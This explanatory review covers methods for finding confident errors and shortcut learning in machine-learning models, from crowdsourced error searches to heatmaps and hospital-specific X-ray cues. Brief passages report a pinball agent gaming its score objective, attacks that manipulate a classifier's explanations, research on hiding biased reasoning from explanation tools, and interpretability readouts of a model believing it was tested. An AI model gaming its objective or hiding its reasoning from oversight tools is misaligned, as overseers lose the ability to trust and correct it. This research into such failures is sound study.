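One illustration uses three groups of photographs, which turned out to contain white chihuahuas, brown dogs and white cats. The program often drew from the two groups of dogs, until it had used up all the chihuahuas, but seldom from the cats. Anyone who saw the three groups could guess that the model was using colour. The researchers already knew this because they had removed every dog that was not black from the training data. The experiment shows that the method can recover a known flaw, but a test on a deployed system would be needed to show that it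 can reveal an unexpected one.

The planted flaws also favoured the method, because removing whole subgroups from the training data produces the clustered errors it assumes. The method further assumes that the available features can describe those clusters, since otherwise no search could do better than chance. The threshold of 0.65 is low for a study of confident errors, as Maurer and Bennette objected.

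Bansal and Weld kept the setting but changed what counts as a useful find. Their utility is

U = Σ (confidence on x) × (similarity of x to the nearest confident error found)

The sum covers every case in the search. A near-copy of a known error adds almost nothing, because the cases around it are already close to a known one. An error in a new region adds a lot, especially if the region contains many high-confidence cases. Finding the best solution would take too much computation, so the program picks the case with the highest expected gain at each step. It did substantially better by this measure than several alternatives, including bandit methods, although the tests again used recreated versions of the four datasets.

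### Combining people and programs

In *Contradict the Machine*, Vandenhof and Law (2019) combined a program with paid workers who invent examples. The program approximates a model's confident answers with short rules, such as that a film review containing "best" but not "bad" is positive. A worker then receives a review that fits the rule and that the model confidently called positive. The worker reports an error if the review is really negative, and otherwise rewrites it as a negative review that still fits the rule, such as "The best part was the end credits". A bandit algorithm chooses which rule to try next.

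Vandenhof and Law tested this on film reviews, food reviews and text messages, creating errors by discarding a cluster of similar examples from the training data. Total utility was 67.5%, 32.1% and 68.5% higher than with the method of Lakkaraju and colleagues. Choosing rules at random worked about as well as using the bandit program, so the program accounted for little of the gain. Workers could invent examples that the model got wrong, while the older method could find only errors already in the collection. The rules helped a great deal except on the film reviews, where their precision was only 60.7%. Invented examples can show that a model can fail in some way, but not how often such cases occur in use.

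Inventing examples is much harder with photographs. Han, Dong and Demartini, in *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets* (2021), instead compared the features a model extracted from a picture with people's descriptions of it. For each test picture on which the model was confident, their program searched for similar pictures twice, once using the model's features and once using the nouns in captions written by five people. If the captions led to more similar pictures than the features did, the program treated the model's answer as suspect. The researchers added the most suspect pictures to the training data with correct labels, retrained the model and repeated the process.

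The model in this experiment was initially trained on only three of the six kinds of object in the test. In one example, a model trained on zebras, birds and trains labelled an aeroplane "bird" with 0.999 confidence. It had no category for aeroplanes, so it could not have labelled the image correctly, but it could have had low confidence. Retraining improved the model's answers and lowered its confidence on some of the remaining errors, turning them into known unknowns that a person could check.

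### CATS4ML

Unlike these experiments, CATS4ML, a contest that Aroyo and Paritosh announced in 2021, had people search a large collection of real photographs without a planted flaw. It used Open Images, a public collection of about nine million photographs in which a machine had assigned most of the labels and people had checked only a small portion. Contestants chose from a short list of labels, such as "bird", "muffin", "athlete" and "funeral", and looked for photographs that the machine had labelled wrongly. They earned points when human raters disagreed with the average score of several models.

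*Is a picture of a bird a bird?* (Parrish, Hao and colleagues, 2024) analyses the results. Over four months, ten people submitted more than 14,000 pairs of a photograph and a label. Removing duplicates and invalid entries left 10,668 pairs. For each pair, 19 raters in the United States, Canada and India said whether the label applied. Another 14 raters then reviewed 8,326 pairs on which a model's answer differed from the majority's or the first raters had disagreed among themselves. The researchers called a verdict clear if at least 66% of raters gave the same answer, which left 6,564 pairs. They compared these verdicts with the answers of six Google image-recognition models from 2015 to 2022.

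| Models that disagreed with the raters | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,784 | 27.2% |
| 1 | 1,207 | 18.4% |
| 2 | 1,426 | 21.7% |
| 3 | 578 | 8.8% |
| 4 | 472 | 7.2% |
| 5 | 387 | 5.9% |
| 6 | 710 | 10.8% |

(The paper prints 2.7% for the 472 pairs, apparently with the digits swapped.)

At least one model disagreed with the raters on 72.8% of the 6,564 pairs, and all six did on 710. The contestants had picked pairs that they expected a machine to get wrong, so these figures are not error rates for ordinary photographs. The models' errors overlapped far more than independent errors would have. By these counts, a model was wrong on about 35% of the pairs on average, so if the errors had been independent, all six models would have been wrong on at most about 13 pairs (0.35⁶ × 6,564). The six models were variants of one design, so they may have shared weaknesses, and some pairs were probably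 difficult for any model.

The raters in the second round also suggested why a model had gone wrong, choosing from a list that two of the researchers had drawn up. A pair could have more than one cause, and the researchers counted any cause that at least a quarter of the raters had picked.

| Suggested cause | All 4,671 pairs analysed | The 710 pairs that fooled all six models |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual depiction of the object | 1,768 (38%) | 234 (33%) |
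| Misleading background | 1,294 (28%) | 212 (30%) |
| Similar appearance, such as a bat labelled "bird" | 1,083 (23%) | 389 (55%) |

Unusual depictions were the most common cause overall, but lookalikes were the main cause among the pairs that fooled every model. Models that relied on shortcuts would be expected to make some errors because of misleading backgrounds, but the raters judged the causes from the photographs alone. Confirming that a model had used the background would require changing the background and checking whether the model's answer changed.

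The contest was meant to find confident errors, but Parrish and colleagues counted how many models disagreed with people and did not report how confident the models were, so the 710 pairs may include both confident errors and errors made with low confidence.

### When people disagree about the right answer

The raters reached no clear verdict on the other 4,104 pairs (38.5% of the total), either splitting between yes and no or often answering "unsure". The share of ambiguous pairs varied widely by label. It was 8% for "chopsticks" and 52% for "bird".

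Some photographs lacked the information needed to choose a label. A person in a white coat may be a physician or have another job that requires one, and a large dinner may or may not be for Thanksgiving. Raters often disagreed about what the word "bird" covers, and were divided or unsure about a painting of a bird, a sports mascot and a roast chicken. Answers also varied by country. For one drawing, most American raters accepted the label "bird", most Canadian raters rejected it, and every Indian rater was unsure.

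The wording of the question also affected the answers. The first group of raters had to say whether a label applied to a photograph, and the second had to say whether a machine's answer was correct. Parrish and colleagues converted the second group's answers to the first group's format and found that the verdict differed on 35.8% of the pairs. Nearly all of these differences were between a clear verdict and an ambiguous one, and only 15 pairs switched between a clear yes and a clear no.

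Disagreement about the right answer is a problem for every search for confident errors, because an answer can only be an error if there is a right one. Attenberg and colleagues explicitly assumed that nobody would dispute the truth about a page once it was known. Lakkaraju and colleagues assumed that the person checking a case would return its true label, although they suggested asking several people if the labels were unreliable. Neither assumption is safe for hate speech, on which reasonable people often disagree. If raters are evenly split on a case, a model that answers "yes" with 0.99 confidence is overconfident, but its answer is not clearly wrong. Parrish and colleagues left disputed cases out when they counted errors, which avoids this difficulty but also hides the overconfidence.

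### ImageNet Roulette

Sometimes the labels themselves are the problem. Aroyo and Paritosh cited two earlier works for unintended behaviours, the journal version of *Beat the Machine* and a 2019 work by the researcher Kate Crawford. The second is apparently *Excavating AI*, an essay by Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen. It examines ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled photographs that researchers had used for a decade to train and test image-recognition systems.

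ImageNet's categories came from WordNet, a dictionary-like database of English, and paid online workers matched photographs to them. The categories for people included racial and sexual slurs as well as judgements of character such as "bad person" and "kleptomaniac". Crawford and Paglen describe a child wearing sunglasses whose photograph was in a category for failures and losers. To show what a model would learn from such data, they released ImageNet Roulette, a website where people could upload their own photograph and see the label a model gave them. The site spread widely in September 2019 as users posted the insulting labels they had received.

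These labels were not confident errors in the sense of Beat the Machine, because the model repeated the kind of label that its training data contained. A test set from the same source could have marked an offensive answer as correct. No photograph can show that someone is a kleptomaniac, so higher accuracy on such categories would only mean that the model reproduced the workers' guesses more closely. ImageNet Roulette was also not a commercial product, and most image-recognition models of the time had learned from a smaller ImageNet set of 1,000 categories, hardly any of which were for people. The website exposed a fault in a dataset, but the effect of that fault on systems in use is harder to establish.

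The ImageNet team announced in the same month that it had judged 1,593 of the 2,832 categories for people unsafe and would remove them, along with about 600,000 photographs. Work on the review had begun earlier, though news reports often presented the removal as a response to the website. The team said the review had taken a year, and Crawford and Paglen themselves recount that ImageNet's photographs of people had become unavailable in January 2019. The website may still have brought the problem to wider attention.

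Michael Lyons (2020), in *Excavating "Excavating AI"*, objected that Crawford and Paglen had published and exhibited photographs of women without their consent. The photographs came from a collection of facial expressions that Lyons had helped to create. Crawford and Paglen's essay had criticised the makers of datasets for doing the same. The objection concerns the project's ethics and does not affect its findings about ImageNet's labels.

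### Automated searches of language models

A language model can receive questions on almost any subject, so there is no fixed collection of cases to divide into groups. Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, used English Wikipedia as the space to search. Their collection contained 7.1 million articles with 28.8 million paragraphs, far too many to test in full. The search works as follows:

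1. A program draws 40 paragraphs from 13 broad subject areas.
2. OpenAI's GPT-4o writes multiple-choice questions about each paragraph, with answers taken from the text, and rephrases them so that an odd wording does not cause an error.
3. The model under test answers without seeing the paragraph. If it gets more than half of the questions on a paragraph wrong, the program marks the paragraph as a "source error".
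4. The program finds other paragraphs with a similar meaning to the source errors, draws 40 of them and starts again from the second step, until it has spent its budget.

The program also tracks which source errors led to further errors and drops the unproductive ones. Like the method of Lakkaraju and colleagues, this search relies on errors clustering, but it follows the errors from one paragraph to the next instead of dividing the whole collection into groups beforehand.

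Song and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. They report that their method found 40.7 times as many errors as Automated Capability Discovery, an earlier method in which a language model invents the test tasks from its own knowledge. That figure counts failed tasks for one method and paragraphs for the other, so it doesn't compare like with like. The comparison with AutoBencher, which builds difficult tests from chosen topics, is fairer because both methods used the same number of questions. On average, the models got 38% of the new method's questions wrong, against 30% of AutoBencher's. For DeepSeek-V3, the figures were 42% and 26%.

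Disputed answers seem to have been less of a problem here than in CATS4ML. Five students compared 1,000 of the questions with their source paragraphs and found every answer correct. Models from the same family also tended to fail on the same questions, though OpenAI's o1-mini was an exception. But the search counted wrong answers without measuring confidence, and a model that has to choose from a list will answer even if it is guessing, so some of the errors may have been known unknowns.

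Other work tries to automate the next step, working out what a set of errors has in common. *Towards Automated Error Discovery* (2025) presents SEEED, a system that studies errors in conversations between people and chatbots. It starts from a list of known error types, each with a definition. A language model summarises a conversation, and SEEED then decides whether the error in it belongs to a known type or a new one. If the type is new, a language model writes a definition. In Beat the Machine, a person would have had to read the errors and describe the pattern. An automatic definition describes what went wrong, but it may not identify the cause.

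None of these automated searches would be necessary if a language model's own confidence gave enough warning. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested this with questions that turn on the meaning of a particular word in a text, when the definition was missing. Some of the words were invented, and others were common words with a new meaning. The study asked DeepSeek V4 Flash 456 such questions and measured its confidence in three ways:

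- how much its answers differed when it answered ten times
- how evenly those ten answers were spread over the options (their entropy)
- how confident it stated that it was

Each measure had an AUC of about 0.62, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. For common words with a new meaning, the two measures based on repeated answers fell to 0.56 and stated confidence fell to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. The model may have applied the usual meaning each time, and so given the same wrong answer with no sign of doubt. Another system, Jev, which reports its confidence in its answers as a score, had AUCs between 0.64 and 0.66 on three sets of questions. Once Jev received the missing definition, this score flagged its remaining errors well.

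## Examining how a model reached its answers

A search for wrong answers can miss a shortcut that produces right ones, such as relying on colour in the invented collection without white dogs. Researchers can instead examine what a model's right and wrong answers depend on. This is easiest when the model is simple enough for a person to read.

### The pneumonia models

In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, hoping that hospitals could safely treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network did better on the test set than a model that used if-then rules. But *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the rule-based model learned a surprising rule, that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

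Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia, but those on the project thought the lower death rate among patients with asthma was probably real. Hospitals had probably admitted most of these patients immediately, some perhaps to intensive care. Caruana (2017), a member of the project, adds that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner. Early and intensive treatment had brought their death rate below that of other pneumonia patients. A hospital that sent them home because of the prediction would have withheld the treatment that made them low-risk.

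The neural network had learned from the same records, so it had probably picked up the same pattern. Caruana worried more about patterns that the rules had not exposed. For instance, pregnant patients might also have received extra treatment, so the network might rate them as low-risk too. The team therefore went ahead only with readable models, even if their AUC was lower. One of these was logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each fact about a patient. It had also learned to treat asthma as lowering risk, but a person could correct that by changing one weight.

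Researchers later used a more flexible kind of readable model, the generalized additive model. It replaces each weight with a curve that people can plot and edit:

log-odds of death = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + …

*Interpretable machine learning* (2019) describes a model of this type with extra terms for pairs of features. The model used data on 14,199 pneumonia patients and again linked asthma to lower risk. In *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), a similar model has an AUC of 0.853 on held-out patients. The AUC did not reveal the error, because the held-out patients with asthma had presumably received the same intensive care as those in the training data. The researchers edited the asthma term so that the model gave patients with asthma an average risk. They call this change conservative, since the true risk may be above average.

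*Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) objects to such repairs. The models estimated a patient's chance of surviving with normal hospital care, but their users wanted to know the chance of surviving at home. Changing the asthma term does not make a model estimate survival at home, and other terms may reflect treatment as well. The objection seems right, but better data would be hard to get. Caruana points out that collecting the correct data for asthma would be unethical because it would mean leaving patients without the care they need.

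In the hospital records, patients with asthma really did die less often, so nobody discovered the asthma pattern through a wrong prediction. The error would have appeared only once a hospital acted on the model.

### How to make a heatmap

A large neural network combines its inputs through many layers, and nobody can read it like a list of rules. A heatmap gives a partial view of one answer at a time by marking the parts of the input that contributed most to it. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, made heatmaps with a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the network's score for an answer, such as "horse", and passes that score back through the layers. Each unit divides the relevance it receives among the units that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions:

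R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / z_j) × R_j

Here R_i is the relevance of unit i, z_ij is its contribution to unit j in the next layer, and z_j is the sum of all contributions to unit j. Every unit passes on all the relevance it receives, so the relevance of all the pixels adds up to the original score.

Suppose a tiny network gives "horse" a score of 10, with 6 points coming from unit A and 4 from unit B. Unit A gets a third of its input from pixel 1 and the rest from pixel 2. Unit B gets three quarters of its input from pixel 2 and the rest from pixel 3.

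| | Through unit A | Through unit B | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Pixel 2 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Pixel 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 10 |

The heatmap would show pixel 2 most strongly. In a real network, a pixel can also have negative relevance, meaning it counted against the answer.

Inspecting thousands of heatmaps individually would take too long, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis, which sorts them into groups:

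1. A program makes a heatmap for every picture in a category.
2. It shrinks the heatmaps to the same small size, such as 20 by 20 squares.
3. It links each heatmap to the few that resemble it most.
4. It estimates the number of groups from the matrix L = D − W, where W records which heatmaps have links between them and D records how many links each has. L has one eigenvalue of zero for every group that has no links to the others. Real groups usually overlap a little, so the program looks for several eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump. (The study used a rescaled version of L.)
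5. A person looks at examples from each group and works out what they have in common.

The program sorts heatmaps instead of photographs because two very different pictures may lead to the same answer for the same reason.

### Horses, aeroplanes and pinball

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two models on PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs covering 20 categories of object. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that summarises small patterns across a picture, and the other was a deep neural network. They had almost the same average precision on horses (80.5% and 81.6%), meaning they were about equally good at ranking pictures with horses above pictures without them.

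The neural network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's often highlighted the bottom left corner, where some pictures had a small tag naming their source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and these pictures all came from the same horse-themed website. Researchers had used the collection for years without noticing the tags.

To check the explanation, the team edited the tag out of a horse picture, and the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled the car "horse". Removing the tag had almost no effect on the neural network's output.

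The tag could not explain all of the classifier's success, because four fifths of the horse pictures lacked it. Spectral relevance analysis sorted the heatmaps into four groups. In one, the classifier had used the horse and rider, and in another it had used hurdles and other parts of a riding competition. In the other two it had used the tag, in upright pictures and in wide ones. The same classifier recognised boats mainly by the water beneath them, and it labelled a shipwreck on dry land "aeroplane".

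The neural network also had a shortcut, which the researchers had missed when they inspected its heatmaps by eye. The network accepted only square pictures, so they had filled the space above and below wide photographs by copying the edge pixels. For an aeroplane in flight, this usually produced plain blue bands, which the network learned to treat as evidence of an aeroplane. Spectral relevance analysis found a separate group of heatmaps that highlighted these bands. The researchers then tried other ways of making the pictures square. Filling the space with random noise reduced the aeroplane score most, while filling it with sky blue reduced the score much less. The network still relied mainly on the aeroplane itself, but the researchers warn that a camera pointed at an empty sky might produce many false alarms.

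"Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn" also describes a neural network that had learned to play the game Video Pinball and scored higher than people. Heatmaps of what influenced the network's moves did not highlight the flippers, which players normally use to keep the ball in play. The network moved the ball only by nudging the table. It sent the ball through one switch four times to earn an extra ball, then through another switch repeatedly for points, without nudging hard enough to incur the game's penalty for tilting. The behaviour was unintended but not an error, since the network was trained only to get a high score.

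Another network, which played the game Breakout, had a fault that was not apparent from its high score. If it lost a ball late in a game with its paddle off-centre, it kept trying to move the paddle further to the side and did not launch the next ball. Play resumed only because the researchers had programmed 10% of its moves to be random.

All of these were benchmark models, not products in use. Lapuschkin and colleagues write that both image classifiers were highly confident about horses and boats, although the models' raw scores are not probabilities. Most of the faults led to correct answers, so counting test-set errors would have missed them. The researchers made the car picture only after the heatmaps drew their attention to the tag.

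### Models trained without labels

The classifiers above learned from pictures that people had labelled. Many newer systems start from a foundation model, which learns from a very large collection of data without labels for any particular task. Developers then adapt that model to many different uses. If the foundation model relies on a shortcut, every system built on it may rely on the same shortcut.

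Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for shortcuts in several unsupervised models. Each model turns a picture x into a list of numbers Φ₁(x), Φ₂(x) and so on, and the similarity of two pictures x and x′ is the sum of Φ_k(x) × Φ_k(x′) over all k. For each number, the researchers made a heatmap of each picture and multiplied the two heatmaps. The sum of these products shows which pairs of regions make the pictures similar.

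Given photographs of two garbage trucks, the model CLIP relied on a text logo in the corner of each image. A medical version relied on writing on chest X-rays. Given pictures of people holding fish, three models responded to the people and not to the fish. Researchers then built classifiers on top of the models and tested them on pictures in which the shortcut no longer helped. They ran a similar test on programs that detect manufacturing defects by comparing a photograph of a product with photographs of faultless ones.

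| Model and task | Change to the test | Before | After | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, types of truck | Logo added to every picture | 85.0% | 80.5% | 85.0% |
| SimCLR, types of fish | Only pictures with people | 82.2% | 78.6% | not tried |
| Barlow Twins, types of fish | Only pictures with people | 83.1% | 75.6% | not tried |
| D2Neighbors, defects | Smoother way of shrinking photographs | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
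| PatchCore, defects | Smoother way of shrinking photographs | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

The figures for trucks and fish are accuracies. The figures for defects are F1 scores, which combine sensitivity with the share of alarms that are correct. A perfect F1 score is 1.

The defect detectors got worse even though the new photographs were of higher quality. Heatmaps showed that D2Neighbors had relied partly on fine-grained noise, which the smoother method removed. The share of defective products it missed rose from 4% to 26%. The researchers only simulated this change, and neither detector was in use in a factory, where the missed products would have continued down the line.

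Blurring every photograph beforehand repaired the detectors, and removing the parts of an early layer that responded most to text repaired CLIP. These repairs changed the underlying model, so every system built on it could benefit.

Kauffmann and colleagues argue that the shortcuts came less from the data than from the way the models learn. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match different crops of the same photograph, and a person in the middle is enough to match them. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, so text in a picture is useful. This explanation is plausible, but CLIP also learned from different pictures, so comparing it with the other models does not fully separate the effect of the data from that of the learning method.

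### Brain scans without the skull

A shortcut can also come from a routine step in preparing data. Researchers who train networks to recognise Alzheimer's disease in brain scans often use software to remove the skull from the images first. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of this step on 990 scans from 159 patients and 990 scans from 201 healthy people of similar age and sex. Average accuracy was 71.1% on scans of the whole head and 81.6% on scans without the skull.

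The team then reduced the scans to pure black and white, which kept the shape of the brain but removed the contrast between its grey and white matter. Networks trained on black-and-white scans without the skull were still 78.1% to 81.6% accurate, depending on the brightness cutoff between black and white. Heatmaps for the ordinary scans without the skull showed most of the relevance along the edge of the brain. These heatmaps were much more similar to those for the black-and-white versions (correlations of 0.51 to 0.58) than to those for whole-head scans (0.08 to 0.23).

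Tinauer and colleagues conclude that removing the skull from brain scans creates a sharp outline, which the networks use as a shortcut. The evidence that the outline matters is good, but it is less clear that using it is a mistake. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, and doctors already use brain volume in diagnosis, whereas a website's tag has nothing to do with horses. The practical risk is that a network will depend on how a particular skull-removal program draws the edge. The study compared the accuracy of research models and did not examine how confident they were in their errors.

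### Repairing shortcuts

Heatmaps can reveal a shortcut, but developers still have to remove it. Many repair methods require developers to know which training pictures contain the misleading cue. One such method, group distributionally robust optimisation, trains a model to do as well as possible on the subgroup where it performs worst. Another, deep feature reweighting, retrains only the last layer on a small dataset in which all subgroups are the same size.

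Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, proposed a method that does not need this information, called counterfactual knowledge distillation:

1. A program changes a picture just enough to change the classifier's answer.
2. A "teacher", either a person or another model, judges whether the change affected the feature that the classifier should use.
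3. If it did not, the altered picture joins the training data with its original label. Otherwise it joins with the new label.
4. The developers retrain the classifier and repeat the process.

For example, a classifier may have learned to recognise blond hair partly from women's faces, because few of the blond people in its training data are men. If the program is asked to make a blond woman "not blond", it may produce a blond man. The teacher would see that the hair had not changed, and the classifier would then receive a correctly labelled picture of a kind it had lacked. Bender and colleagues judge the repair by the share of altered pictures in which the teacher finds that the right feature has changed, rather than by ordinary accuracy, because the test pictures may contain the same shortcut.

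Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five methods for repairing models that rely on misleading cues. They used small datasets with very strong shortcuts, and made two versions of each with the misleading cue distributed differently. Methods that used explanations of the model generally did better than those that did not, and counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent. Both researchers had helped develop that method, so the comparison is not fully independent. Earlier comparisons of other repair methods had mixed results, and in some of them ordinary training matched or beat the repair methods.

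Four of the five methods required a subgroup label for each picture. The researchers tested these four with the true labels and again with labels from spectral relevance analysis. The analysis worked poorly for complicated cues and very small subgroups. This is a serious limitation because shortcuts are also hardest to notice by other means in small subgroups. The researchers also could not reliably choose the best repaired model, because the pictures set aside for checking included so few examples of the subgroup.

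### How far to trust a heatmap

A convincing heatmap may not describe the model. Researchers can check this by replacing a network's trained weights with random numbers. The network can then no longer recognise anything, so its heatmaps should change a great deal. Some popular methods fail this check, including guided backpropagation, which still produces nearly the same picture. That picture mostly traces edges in the photograph, and a viewer could mistake the outline for evidence that the network had recognised the object.

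Different methods can also give different impressions of the same network. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared relevance propagation with sensitivity analysis, which measures how much a small change to each pixel would alter the output. A network trained to play Breakout had learned to send the ball through a tunnel at the side of the wall. Relevance propagation highlighted the tunnel, but sensitivity analysis did not.

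Attackers can also manipulate a model's explanations. *Model Science* (Biecek and Samek, 2025) describes an attack on a classifier that explains its answers by pointing to similar examples. After subtle changes to a picture of a bird, the classifier explained its answer with examples of cars. The paper also cites a survey of ways to hide a model's biased reasoning from explanation tools.

Even an accurate heatmap shows only where the important pixels are. Bender and colleagues note that heatmaps can miss a model's reliance on colour or size, and cannot highlight something that is absent. In the invented example of cats and dogs, the heatmap for a white dog might highlight its fur. A viewer could reasonably conclude that the classifier was using the animal and not the background, without suspecting that the fur's colour mattered.

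*Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues, 2026) describes a method intended to make heatmaps more specific. The method rewrites a picture as a sum of patterns from a fixed list, such as edges of a certain angle and size, plus a remainder so that nothing is lost. It then assigns relevance to the patterns instead of the pixels. Developers can remove a misleading pattern from the input, which prevents the model from using it by another route. The result depends on the list, because a cue that matches none of the patterns ends up in the remainder.

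The best way to address doubts about heatmaps is to test what they suggest by other means. Adding and removing the tag changed the horse classifier's answer, which is evidence that it relied on the tag even if its heatmaps were unreliable.

### Explanations in words

Researchers can run a similar test inside a language model. When Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a map of its internal activity suggested that it first arrived at "Texas" and then at "Austin". Anthropic researchers replaced the activity for Texas with the activity for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". Such maps take a lot of human work for every question, so researchers have looked for explanations that are quicker to produce.

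One approach, which Anthropic researchers published in 2026, is the natural language autoencoder. It uses two adapted copies of the language model under study. One copy turns an activation, a list of numbers from inside the model, into a short description in English. The other copy sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Training rewards them for a close match, which the researchers measure as

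FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean)

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than predicting the mean. It was between about 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that this measure tests the wrong thing. A description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does, much as a library's shelf mark identifies a book without describing its contents. For instance, a description may state that the model believes someone is testing it. Anthropic's researchers found that the frequency of such descriptions changed as expected when they made prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that the result would be the same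 if the activation recorded only that a prompt looks artificial, which they think is possible.

The Anthropic researchers acknowledge that the descriptions can contain made-up details. The company advises reading them for general themes and confirming findings by other methods. In one such check, the descriptions indicated that a model writing a couplet planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, converted both versions back into numbers, and added the difference to the model's activity. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. This shows that the activation influenced the choice of word, which identifying the activation alone would not show. Šekrst and Geld accept that such edits reveal a causal connection, but not that the activation is a belief or a plan. The added numbers might work like an extra instruction in the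 prompt.

A description can be useful to developers even if that question remains open. For early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions suggested that the model was treating an English-speaking user as Russian, although nothing in the prompt pointed to this. The researchers searched the training data and found prompts that someone had translated without translating the replies.

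## Medical models tested at new hospitals and on altered inputs

Lapuschkin and colleagues tested a suspected shortcut by pasting a website's tag onto a picture of a car. Medical researchers run similar tests on diagnostic models. They often start with external validation, which means testing a finished model on data from a different place or time than the data used to build it.

An ordinary test set comes from the same hospitals as the training data, so it often contains the same misleading cues. Delzer and Bender mention models that detected cancer from the way a particular laboratory had stained its tissue samples. At a laboratory with different stains, such a model would lose its cue and probably score lower.

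A lower score at a new hospital does not show what caused the drop, because the patients, the scanners and the way doctors label cases may all differ. To find the cause, researchers change only one thing in an input and see whether the model's answer changes. They need a comparison, because almost any edit shifts a model's output a little. An edited input, like an invented example, does not show how often a model fails in real use.

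### X-rays that gave away their hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They trained neural networks of the same design as CheXNet, a well-known research model, and none of these networks was in clinical use. Pneumonia was far more common in the data from Mount Sinai Hospital (34.2% of X-rays) than in those from the National Institutes of Health, or NIH (1.2%), and Indiana University's network (1.0%). The AUCs were:

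| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the mixed test set but did much worse on each hospital separately. AUC measures how often an X-ray showing pneumonia gets a higher score than one that does not, across all such pairs. In the mixed data, about three quarters of the pairs contain X-rays from different hospitals. A network that recognises the hospital can get most of these mixed pairs right by always giving the Mount Sinai X-ray the higher score.

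The value of this trick is easy to calculate. Suppose a rule ignores the lungs and simply ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one. Let a be the share of pneumonia cases that come from Mount Sinai and b the share of other cases that do. Pairs from the same hospital are ties, which count as half:

AUC = a(1 − b) + ½[ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)] = ½ + (a − b)/2

Mount Sinai supplied 91.5% of the pneumonia cases and 20.1% of the others, so predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.857. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule on their test set, almost exactly what the network trained at Mount Sinai achieved on the same mixed set by looking at the images.

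The researchers then trained a network to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. It correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. Heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side, but the token was not essential. When the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

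A hospital that builds a model only for its own patients could have the same problem. Another network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 Mount Sinai X-rays came from the inpatient or emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%).

A pneumonia model that can recognise a hospital does not necessarily do so. Zech and colleagues tested whether it does by altering the training data. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, each with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

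| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on both together | AUC on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals that supplied its training data. Its score at the training hospitals rose as the rates became more unequal, but all four unequal versions scored lower in Indiana than the equal one. A developer who chose among the five versions in the usual way, by their scores at the training hospitals, would have picked the one that scored lowest in Indiana.

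The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia. Combining data from two hospitals did no visible harm, since the network trained on both had the highest Indiana score of the three in the first experiment, although 0.931 was a poor estimate of that score. Some of the difference in pneumonia rates came from labelling, because the software used on Mount Sinai's reports counted a case whenever a radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

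The networks' confidence was also poorly calibrated at new hospitals. The slope of a calibration plot should be 1, but it ranged from 0.047 for the network trained at Mount Sinai and tested at NIH to 10.4 for the network trained at NIH and tested at Mount Sinai.

### COVID-19 and the letters on an X-ray

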